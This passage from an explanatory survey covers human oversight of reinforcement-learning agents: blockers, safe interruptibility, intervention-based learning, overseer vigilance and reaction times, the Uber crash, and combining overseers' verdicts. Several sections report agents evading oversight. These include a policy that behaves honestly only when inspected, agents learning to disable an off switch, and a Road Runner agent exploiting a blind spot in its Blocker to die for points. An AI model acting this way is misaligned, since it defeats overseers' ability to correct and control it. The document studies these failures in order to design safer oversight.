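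A single step can be enough here because the operator usually reacts before the failure. In MBHI, the human labels only the obstacle and the program looks ahead. WHIRL instead relies on the human to look ahead and learns from when they step in. On a drawer-opening task, the human controlled 1.8 percent of steps near the end of training, compared with 11.3 percent for a similar system without the model. Across five tasks, the finished policies succeeded 15 to 30 percentage points more often.

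These results come from one operator, with one training run per task and method, and each task started from 15 to 30 demonstrations. WHIRL also works only if the human can foresee trouble and take control of the hand. The model learns that operator's habits along with the real risks, so Yin and colleagues expect it to need adjusting for someone much more or less cautious.

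## What does the agent learn from being stopped?

When an overseer replaces an agent's action, the environment receives a different action from the one the agent chose. A reinforcement-learning program learns from records of the form (state, action, reward, next state), so its designer has to decide which of the two actions to record. The wrong choice can teach the agent the opposite of what the overseer meant.

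### Whose action goes into the record?

For example, a delivery robot at a busy road might have two actions, "cross" and "wait". Its reward measures only speed, so crossing would earn 1 and waiting earns 0.4. The overseer changes every "cross" to "wait". For simplicity, each episode lasts one step, and the robot tries each action half the time. Its estimate of an action's value starts at 0, then equals the average reward recorded for that action.

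| Record after a block | Learned value of "cross" | Learned value of "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| "cross", with the reward for waiting | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "cross", with a penalty of −1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| "wait", with the reward for waiting | 0 (never updated) | 0.4 |
| "wait", with a penalty of −1 | 0 (never updated) | −0.3 |

In the first row the robot has no reason to prefer waiting, and would step into the road as soon as the overseer left. The second row has the intended effect and matches the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, which penalises the action the agent proposed. The third row looks safe only because the estimate for "cross" happened to start low. If it had started at 1, the robot would propose crossing for ever. The last row is the worst, because the robot learns that waiting is bad.

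Xu and colleagues store the action that the environment received, which is the replacement if the agent's action was blocked. They avoid the problem in the last row by basing the penalty on the Blocker's danger score instead of on the block. The agent therefore loses reward for being close to the obstacle rather than for braking.

They also tried leaving the penalty out. In PuckWorld, reaching the target gives a reward of 100 and hitting the obstacle gives −100. They estimated that an agent with no knowledge of the obstacle would hit it about a quarter of the time, for an average of ¾ × 100 − ¼ × 100 = 50. The agents did somewhat better, but only because the Blocker missed some collisions and the agents learned from them. With a perfect Blocker and no penalty, they would have learned nothing about the obstacle.

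### Interruptions that leave the learned policy unchanged

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to learn nothing from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to switch the robot off and carry it in. Fetching therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner still prefers it to fetch boxes. A more capable agent might learn to disable the off switch.

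Their proof uses an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5:

- In state 1, action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is.
- In state 2, action a earns 1 again, but at least half the time the operator forces the agent to take b, which earns nothing there.

Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With interruptions, it is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, even if the operator never steps in again after the second step. Always choosing b is worth 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account chooses b.

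Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, both move their estimate Q(s, a) towards a target made up of the reward r and the estimated value of what follows:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

If the operator forces b in state 2, Sarsa lowers its estimate for going there because of the bad result. Q-learning bases that estimate on the best action in state 2, so it stays at 2. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that despite repeated interruptions it approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Sarsa isn't, but it becomes so if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the operator forced a different one.

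The result depends on assumptions that suit the example of the wet robot better than that of the pedestrian in the road. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct. If it leaves out the danger, as the delivery robot's does, a robot that learns as though nobody had interrupted it will learn to cross. The proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must sometimes fail to happen, although their probability may approach 1. An overseer who blocks every catastrophe deliberately breaks this condition. Finally, like most of learning theory, the proof assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake.

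### How other algorithms respond to an overseer

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the same can be done for algorithms that search directly for a good policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory to these algorithms. They added one element to the Markov decision process, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. This probability depends on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

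They tested this with a task that an agent can do in a simulation or for real. Doing the task as intended earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in each. When the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

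| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 |
| Sarsa with the change | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | simulated | exploits | tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | real | honest | exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and the changed Sarsa keep walking into the supervisor's check because their estimates don't account for the supervisor. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for one that changes its current action, so it goes where nobody checks. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and keep those that earn the most reward, however they earn it, which leads to a policy that behaves well only under inspection. Langlois and Everitt call the algorithms with the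 lowest reward arguably the best here, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

In another test, ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable an off switch, while Q-learning and a modified Sarsa left it alone. But the last two did worse in a world where the agent could drink whisky, which made most of its later actions random. They drank it because their estimates did not account for the randomness, just as they had not accounted for the off switch.

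Langlois and Everitt point out that if the program records the action the agent intended, the modification becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, it would also learn to avoid the off switch. A penalty for blocked actions has the same drawback, because it works only if the agent can connect it with the action it intended. The agent can then escape the penalty by keeping away from the danger or by finding places where nobody catches it. A Blocker that watches every step equally well leaves only the first option, but real Blockers have blind spots.

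### Why a large penalty can't replace blocking

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the penalty teaches the agent enough for the overseer to stop blocking after a while. A person first blocked every catastrophe, as in their main scheme. After that, catastrophic actions went through, but the agent received the penalty for them. The penalty exceeded the best total score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so the agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. They couldn't make the penalty this large in Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm cut every reward down to +1 or −1.

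The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

The agent may still attempt catastrophes because some of its choices are random, or because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other things. To tell these causes apart, Saunders and colleagues took the agent that had mastered Pong with the Blocker in place and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe when they switched off the randomness, the learning, or both.

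| How the agent picks actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Partly at random | no | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | no | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness raised the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13, which suggests that randomness was not the main cause. Stopping the learning but keeping the randomness cut them to one in 333, and with both switched off there were none. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability that the network gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

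The agent could forget the penalty because, once it avoids the bottom of the screen, its new experience contains no penalties, while training on the rest of the game keeps changing the same network. Eventually the network would rate "down" as acceptable again, and the agent would try it, be penalized, and relearn to avoid it. An agent that always takes the most probable action probably does worse because it moves down every time "down" ranks highest.

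So in this experiment, the Blocker had to stay for as long as the agent kept learning. One could instead freeze the agent, and the last row of the table is encouraging. But an agent whose probabilities vary this much might have been frozen at a bad moment, and a frozen agent can't adapt to anything new.

### Keeping the bad memories

Xu and colleagues address the forgetting directly. Their agent learns from a replay buffer, which stores up to a million past steps and supplies a random batch of 512 for each update. Unsafe steps are rare, and in an ordinary buffer new safe steps gradually replace them. Xu and colleagues therefore keep safe and unsafe steps in separate buffers and draw equally from both. If one stored step in 1,000 were unsafe, an ordinary buffer would supply about one unsafe step every two batches on average, while theirs supplies 256 in every batch.

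Drawing so many unsafe steps would make the network greatly overestimate how common danger is. The program corrects for this with importance sampling, which multiplies each step's influence by the true share of its kind, safe or unsafe, divided by that kind's share of the batch. Here an unsafe step gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 and a safe one 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. On average the unsafe steps then have no more influence than before, but every update includes some of them, so the network can't drift for long before training on them again.

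The evidence that the split buffer helps is indirect. HIRL failed on most of Xu and colleagues' tasks, but it had significantly fewer catastrophes than the same learning algorithm without a Blocker. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the split buffer. However, the two methods also differed in the blocking and the penalty, and no experiment changed only the buffer.

### When can the safeguard be removed?

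An agent can sometimes be safe without its safeguard if training has ended and the rule for intervening meets certain conditions. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, work out what those conditions are. Their algorithm, SAILR, needs a backup policy μ, such as braking, and an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk of ending up in an unsafe state if the agent takes action a and the backup policy then takes over. It intervenes if

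Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

where Q̄(s, μ) is the risk if the backup policy takes over immediately and η is a small threshold. This difference is the "advantage" in the title. If the proposed action carries a 12 percent risk and braking now carries 2 percent, the difference is 10 points and SAILR brakes. If the car is already skidding and will crash whatever the backup policy does, the difference is zero and SAILR leaves the agent in control, since taking over would achieve nothing.

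When the backup policy intervenes, SAILR records the action the agent chose, a reward of −1, and zero reward from then on. The backup policy steers the agent to safety, but SAILR leaves those steps out of the agent's records. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent receives a penalty and also loses any reward it could still have earned.

Suppose that training finds a policy whose total reward in this altered problem is within ε of the best possible. Wagener and colleagues prove two things about how it performs without the safeguard, if Q̄ never understates the risk and η is zero:

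- risk of the learned policy ≤ estimated risk of the backup policy from the start + ε
- reward lost compared with any other policy π* ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

Here P is the discounted probability that π* would have triggered an intervention. With γ = 0.99, a policy that has a 1 percent probability of triggering one could be better by up to 2 points out of a possible 100. If the threshold is above zero, the risk bound grows by up to η / (1 − γ), so even η = 0.001 can add up to 10 percentage points.

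The weak point is ε, which measures a shortfall in total reward, yet the first bound adds it to a probability. When the total can reach 100, a policy within 1 percent of the best can have an ε of 1, and the bound then limits the risk only to at most 1, which is true of any probability. A larger penalty shrinks this term but loosens the bound on lost reward. And nobody can normally measure ε for a neural network.

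SAILR assumes that the set of unsafe states is known, that the backup policy is safe from the starting state, and that someone can estimate that policy's risk. It doesn't require knowledge of the environment's dynamics or a backup policy that is good at the task. When nobody can write the safety rule down, a Blocker could stand in for the set of unsafe states, but the guarantee would then cover only the unsafe states the Blocker recognises.

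SAILR also needs at least one permitted action in every state where it might intervene. Otherwise the agent can reach a point where every action brings the penalty, and its best strategy may be to collect as much reward as possible on the way there. This probably explains a result with a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a certain range of heights. A simple rule that looked one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the trained robot was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. With a rule that planned several steps ahead, the robot stayed safe. The absence of violations during supervised training is therefore poor evidence that the agent has learned to be safe by itself.

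### Why avoiding interventions doesn't define a task

The agents described so far also received a reward for their task. Some methods drop this reward and train the agent only on the overseer's interventions, assuming that an agent nobody needs to stop must be doing well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows when this works and when it fails.

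A policy π can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. If this frequency is d(s, a), and the supervisor stops the agent with probability φ(s, a), the policy's intervention rate is the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all states and actions. The frequencies that policies can produce form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Because the intervention rate is a weighted sum of these frequencies, the frequencies that minimise it form one face of the polytope, which may be anything from a single corner to a large flat side.

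If a supervisor stops every departure from the one best policy, only that policy avoids intervention, so an agent that learns to avoid interventions has learned the task. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, a huge number of policies avoid intervention, and most of them are useless. A supervisor who intervenes only to prevent catastrophes, as in the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, is much closer to the second case.

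Pronovost and colleagues used RLIF, a 2024 method that gives a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise, to train a simulated lunar lander. A supervisor stopped the lander when it descended too fast near the ground. The lander learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground. According to their analysis, this happens because all policies that are never stopped receive the same reward, and among these RLIF favours whichever acts most randomly.

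Their remedy, RIFT, starts from a prior policy π₀ that already has some idea of the task, and maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ]

The first term penalises interventions. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and ω is the weight on this term. When ω is small, the agent puts avoiding interventions first, and among the policies that do so it prefers those that resemble π₀. The exact value of ω is not critical, as results stayed near their best when it varied by a factor of ten to a hundred.

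The RIFT lander landed, and when the supervisor also stopped it at speeds the expert had used, it learned to come down more slowly than in any of its training examples and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. The table shows the percentage of successful landings with a different supervisor, which stops the lander whenever an action is clearly worse than the expert's.

| Supervisor's behaviour | RLIF | RIFT |
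|---|---|---|
| Stops the lander at once | 62 | 99 |
| Stops it 8 steps late | 27 | 100 |
| Stops it 32 steps late | 1 | 99 |
| Misses 99 percent of the steps that call for a stop | 20 | 95 |
| Wrongly stops about 90 percent of good flights | 67 | 91 |
| Wrongly stops about 99 percent of good flights | 59 | 61 |

RLIF also does well when interventions are highly informative, as the theory predicts. All these figures come from simulated supervisors, and RLIF here means the same program with ω set to zero. The figures measure how well the lander learned its task, not how safe it was while learning. A stop that comes 32 steps late can still teach the agent something, but the crash has probably happened by then.

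The prior policy is the main obstacle for an overseer who can only judge. Pronovost and colleagues made theirs by imitating recordings of an expert, which aren't available when nobody can demonstrate the task. A prior that contains no information about the task doesn't help either. When they used one trained on interventions alone, which succeeded about half the time, RIFT hardly improved it. But a task reward can also be used to choose among the policies that the interventions don't rule out, as Saunders and colleagues do with Atari scores. Pronovost and colleagues note that a task-reward term fits easily into their objective.

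Pronovost and colleagues also found that the program should not treat an emergency stop as the end of the agent's future rewards. Suppose the agent expects a further 20 points from the state where the supervisor stopped it. The action is worth −1 if the program treats the stop as final, but −1 + 0.99 × 20 = 18.8 if it treats the stop as a break in the recording. When stops were final, the lander gave up landing to avoid them, even when the penalty was zero. SAILR deliberately treats interventions as final because its agent is meant to put avoiding them above almost everything else. RIFT has to balance avoiding interventions against staying close to the prior.

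### Learning from takeovers

If the human takes the controls instead of just pressing a stop button, the agent can also learn from what the human does next. HG-DAgger, for example, trains the agent to imitate the human's actions during each takeover. Pronovost and colleagues point out that it ignores the timing of the takeover, which shows that the agent had just done something the human disliked. A car trained this way may learn to swerve back from the edge of the road without learning to stay away from it.

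Other methods use both the timing of the stop and the human's correction. In RIFT, the program can add the human's actions after a stop to its data as examples of behaviour that needed no intervention. The robot hand trained by Yin and colleagues also learns from when its operator presses the pedal. A person who can only say that something looks dangerous can supply the timing but not the correction.

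## How reliable is the human overseer?

An overseer has to notice what the agent is doing, judge whether it is dangerous, and act in time. An attentive person may still react too slowly, and two attentive, quick people may disagree about what is dangerous.

### Noticing: attention fades within half an hour

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for brief, occasional signals and missed more of them the longer they watched. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. The largest analysis it describes combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and compared how well people could tell signals from non-signals at the start and end of a watch. The average drop was 0.71 times the typical random variation in the scores.

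Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026) that psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at recognising a signal, more reluctant to report one when in doubt, or prone to brief lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once.

An overseer is likely to get worse at catching catastrophic actions as the agent learns, because those actions become rarer. An analysis of 30 studies suggests that people start out expecting too many signals, then grow more reluctant and report fewer as they find out how rare signals are. In another experiment, where between 2 and 36 percent of the displays contained a signal, people detected a smaller share of the signals when signals were rarer. Catastrophic actions in Pong were even rarer than the signals in that experiment.

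Driving studies also mostly find that vigilance declines over time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people watching for hazards in a simulated self-driving car detected 30 percent fewer at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). New Atlas reports that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent in a 40-minute follow-up. The simulator study *Mind the road* found that reactions to hazards slowed slightly over time under partial automation, but it found no significant effect of time overall.

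*Underload on the Road* reports that most of the decline in vigilance comes in the first 15 minutes. The human oversight phase in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments lasted four and a half hours per game. Mackworth found that telling people to concentrate harder had no effect, but a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or even eliminate the decline. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also helped considerably. An overseer therefore needs frequent breaks, and somebody has to pause the agent or take over during each one.

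### A safety driver who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator in the driver's seat had much the same job as an overseer. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds:

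- **6 seconds before impact:** The operator looked down towards a phone, which was streaming a television show.
- **5.6 seconds:** The car's sensors detected the pedestrian. The software kept changing its mind about whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
- **1.2 seconds:** The software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back the brakes for one second in such cases, without alerting the operator, because it might be a false alarm.
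- **1 second:** The operator looked up.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator began to steer away.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and had glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes.

The operator was breaking a company rule against using phones, so this was more than a lapse of attention. But the NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop monitoring a system because it rarely fails. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had also identified 18 operators who broke the phone rule in the 11 months before the crash, even though supervisors rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing cameras.

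About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they support using an automatic shield for dangers that engineers can formalise, even when a person is watching.

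When Uber resumed testing, each car had two people again and kept its factory-fitted emergency braking. A camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Drivers had to take a break after two hours, but attention declines much sooner than that in most experiments.

### Acting: how far does a machine travel before a person reacts?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reviews how long drivers need to take control from an automated car. In an analysis of 520 cases from the research literature, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers give a shorter average of 1.14 seconds. Some of the difference may come from what the drivers were doing. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) found longer times when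 drivers were holding a device or looking away from the road.

The table shows how far a machine travels in these times, before the person has done anything.

| Machine and speed | In 1.14 seconds | In 2.72 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm at 0.25 m/s | 0.29 m | 0.68 m |
| Car at 5 km/h | 1.6 m | 3.8 m |
| Car at 50 km/h | 16 m | 38 m |
| Car at 100 km/h | 32 m | 76 m |

If a person takes 2.72 seconds to react, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres before it starts braking and another 14 metres before it stops, about 52 metres in total. When even one failure is unacceptable, it is not enough for the average reaction to be fast enough. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in situations where the average was longer, so the slowest reactions may be far slower than the average.

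These times may also be too optimistic for an overseer, because researchers usually measure them from the moment the car issues an alert. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, alerts cut takeover time by 64.7 percent, which implies that a person without one would take almost three times as long. An overseer is there to catch dangers that the machine doesn't recognise, so often there will be no alert. Even when there is one, it may come too late. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned the driver only about half a second before they left the lane.

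### Why experimenters slow the environment down

An agent that picks ten actions a second takes about 11 actions before a person with a reaction time of 1.14 seconds can respond, and about 27 if the reaction time is 2.72 seconds. The environment would have to run 11 to 27 times slower for the person to judge every action before it takes effect.

People can work faster when they know exactly what to look for. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, overseers judged an action every 0.8 seconds on average in Pong and every 0.4 seconds in Space Invaders. In Pong they could see the paddle approaching the forbidden zone and get ready to block the next move. They would have no time to prepare for a danger that appeared suddenly.

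Gravity and momentum can't be slowed down the way a video game or simulator can, but an engineer can make a real machine move more slowly. After the crash, Uber lowered its maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h, which cuts the distance covered in 2.72 seconds from 55 to 30 metres and the braking distance by more than two-thirds. But a car that has only driven at 40 km/h hasn't learned to drive at 72, and the other cars on the road don't slow down with it. Some tasks, such as the Jenga task, can't be done slowly, so the human needs lookahead or simulated behaviour to judge.

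### Late and missing feedback

Slow reactions also affect what the agent learns. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested this with a simulated observer that watched an agent navigate a small maze. The observer gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In one version, 70 percent of this feedback arrived one or two moves late. The observer could also miss moves, or stop giving feedback permanently after 30 episodes.

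Adding the observer's feedback to the maze's own reward helped the agent learn faster when the feedback came without delay. When it was delayed, the agent learned no better than one without an observer, because much of the praise and blame went to the wrong moves. Less frequent feedback slowed every method. An agent that learned only from the observer did particularly badly and stopped improving once the observer had left.

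DQN-TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over the last few moves instead of assigning it all to the latest one. It also estimates the observer's approval separately from the maze's reward, and relies on the approval less over time. The agent learned fastest with this method and kept improving after the observer left, even though the program's assumptions about the delays were wrong.

When feedback is only advice, the agent can still learn from a late comment on a wrong turn. But a late block fails to prevent the harm, and it can also give wrong training data to the Blocker, which learns from the overseer's decisions. If the overseer presses the button two steps late, the program records two dangerous steps as safe.

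### Judging: errors and disagreements

If the safety rule is subjective, no measurement can settle whether a verdict was correct, but people can still be wrong by their own standards. Suppose a tired overseer lets a car follow another at 20 metres. If the same person later watches the recording and says the gap was unacceptable, the original verdict was an **error**. The mislabelled frames in Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner data are errors in this sense. If a colleague watches the recording just as carefully and finds 20 metres acceptable, the two have a **disagreement**, because they hold different standards.

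Taking the majority of several labels for the same situation can correct errors. If a person labels a situation wrongly 10 percent of the time, the majority of three labels is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. This works only if the errors are independent. If the person always overlooks cyclists on the left, more labels from that person won't correct the error.

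More labels do not resolve disagreements. If 60 percent of careful people find a gap unsafe, asking another 10,000 people only measures the 60 percent more precisely. If the labels are pooled without recording who gave each one, 60 percent "unsafe" could mean that everyone is unsure or that two camps are each quite certain. To tell these apart, researchers have to show the same people the same situations more than once.

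Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how consistently people time their interventions. They recorded 100 failures by a robot on 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 39 percent differed by about 0.7 to 1.7 seconds and 13 percent by more than 3.3 seconds, which is long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 46 metres. The videos were identical each time, so this variation came from the operators. With only two operators, the study can't show how much people differ in general.

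### Learning from an inconsistent overseer

If an overseer sometimes stops an action and sometimes lets it through, the same action can lead to very different rewards. Most methods learn only the average reward. GAINS, a method from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, estimates the whole range of possible rewards and chooses actions mainly by the worse part of that range.

Suppose action A always leads to a total reward of 6, while action B leads to 10 in 70 percent of cases and −1 in the other 30 percent, when the human intervenes. B has the higher average, at 6.7. But GAINS, as set in one of the experiments, compares actions by the average of their worst 70 percent of outcomes. That average is 6 for A and about 5.3 for B, so GAINS chooses A.

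In the simulated experiments, people decided when to intervene and a trained program supplied the corrections. This resembles an overseer who can judge but not demonstrate, although somebody had to train the program first. On a box-arranging task, the finished GAINS policy succeeded in 94 percent of trials without any safety violations. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed the cautious choice of actions, the success rate fell by 13 percent and there were on average 28 more violations during training. GAINS therefore makes training safer, but it does not make the human intervene sooner.

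Another approach is to let the program decide when the human is probably wrong. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) treat each intervention as a statement that the human's action is better than the robot's. The program gives this statement a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = σ(Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, robot's current action))

Here Q is the program's estimate of future reward, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weight is about 0.88 if Q is 2 points higher for the human's action than for the robot's, and about 0.12 if it is 2 points lower.

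Letting the program judge whether the human was right to intervene is sensible when the human is a clumsy operator and the reward describes the task well, but risky when the human is the only source of knowledge about danger. The reward in OHP-RL is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so it contains no penalty for harm. If a dangerous shortcut completes the task faster, the program may learn to treat the intervention that prevented it as a mistake.

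### What happens when people's preferences are pooled

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* examines a crowd whose members want different things but agree on what is unsafe. Each person's reward for a step is the sum of two parts:

r(s, a) = r_user(s, a) + r_share(s, a)

The first part, r_user, differs from person to person. The second part is −K for everyone if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that if K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, and so will a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons. For runs of L steps, K must be greater than 2L × (the largest absolute value of r_user). If runs last 50 steps and r_user lies between −1 and 1, K has to exceed 100, because personal tastes can make a difference of at most 100 between two runs.

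The paper also proves that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model learns that group's entire ranking. With 100 possible runs, the share that guarantees this is between 50 and 99 percent, depending on how far apart the group ranks the runs that people disagree about.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* tests this in two simulated tasks where the majority supplied ten times as much data as everyone else. In one, the majority wanted a robot to stand still and the minority wanted it to run, but everyone wanted it to stay out of unsafe areas. The trained model rated safe behavior above unsafe behavior, as the theory predicts, and overrated the behavior that the majority liked. The paper's remedy is to learn a separate skill for each kind of user, then train a higher-level policy to combine these skills for a new task. Since every user wants the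 robot to avoid the unsafe areas, every skill should avoid them.

This result means that even a very unbalanced group of people can teach a program to avoid dangers that everyone recognises. However, it assumes that people share a safety standard. If they disagree about what is unsafe, the program may learn the standard of whoever supplies the most labels, even if that person just happened to work the most shifts.

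### One overseer, a majority or the most cautious view?

A project with several overseers has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Suppose three overseers each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly block 5 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The last column shows what happens to an action that only one of the three finds unacceptable, even after careful thought.

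| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Disputed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 10% | 5% | depends on who is on duty |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | allowed |
| Any of the three can block | 0.1% | 14.3% | blocked |

Using **one overseer** costs the least and, if the same person does all the watching, gives the Blocker a single standard to learn. But nobody catches that person's errors, and people with a different standard have no say.

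Blocking an action only when two of three overseers press the button reduces both missed dangers and needless blocks, but it takes three times the labour of a single overseer. It can also overrule the only person who noticed a real danger. And it is slower, because the block has to wait for the second press.

Acting on the most cautious overseer's view almost eliminates misses. It is also the fastest option, because the first person to react stops the action. But false alarms increase with every additional overseer. With ten people, the false-alarm rate would reach 40 percent, and the agent might no longer be able to learn the task. One unusually anxious person could also block everything.

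The figures for three people are the best case, because people who watch the same monotonous scene may lose concentration at the same time or rely on each other to pay attention. Three people who always made the same errors would be no better than one.

For catastrophes, the natural choice is the most cautious rule, which blocks an action if any overseer blocks it, because a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. This rule works best for dangers that people agree on, where a lone block usually means the others were too slow. When overseers disagree about what is dangerous, someone has to decide whose standard to use, and that choice can't be made statistically.

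When overseers disagree about which actions are unsafe, the threshold of a Blocker trained on their pooled labels can determine how many must object before an action is blocked, without anyone noticing. Suppose the Blocker's score matches the share of people who would call an action unsafe. A threshold of 0.02 then blocks any action that more than one person in 50 objects to, while a threshold of 0.5 follows the majority. Lowering the threshold to avoid misses therefore also gives small minorities a veto. If researchers recorded who gave each label, they could train a separate Blocker for each overseer and choose openly how to combine the verdicts.

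## How reliable is the program that imitates the overseer?

A Blocker can miss catastrophes even if its overseer never did, because it also has to classify actions in situations the overseer never saw. Saunders and colleagues encountered this problem in the Atari game Road Runner.

### How the agent got past the Blocker in Road Runner

The player controls a bird that runs from a coyote, and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Losing a life on Level 1 counted as a catastrophe. The bird usually dies by touching the coyote, which it can easily avoid on Level 1 by running away.

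However, dying can sometimes raise the agent's score. If the bird dies at exactly the right moment, the player repeats part of Level 1 and can collect more points there. An agent takes a long time to master Level 2, and until then it can score more by dying than by moving on. Reinforcement-learning agents were already known to discover this trick, and a Blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would have ruled it out.

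With the first Blocker, deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few spikes that coincided with low scores, so the agent wasn't profiting from them. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual version of the trick, but the agent had learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looks different from the others.

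They then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained it again.

| Oversight | Average deaths per frame | Average frames per death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Correcting a few wrong labels took twenty minutes and made deaths 20 times rarer, which shows how many deaths such errors can cause. But the aim was to have no deaths, and at the new rate there would be about 1,600 in another 16 million frames.

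### Why held-out data did not reveal the weakness

One cause of the failure was distribution shift. The labels covered a beginner's play, so the Blocker had to extrapolate when the agent improved and reached new positions. This would happen even if the agent gained nothing from the Blocker's mistakes.

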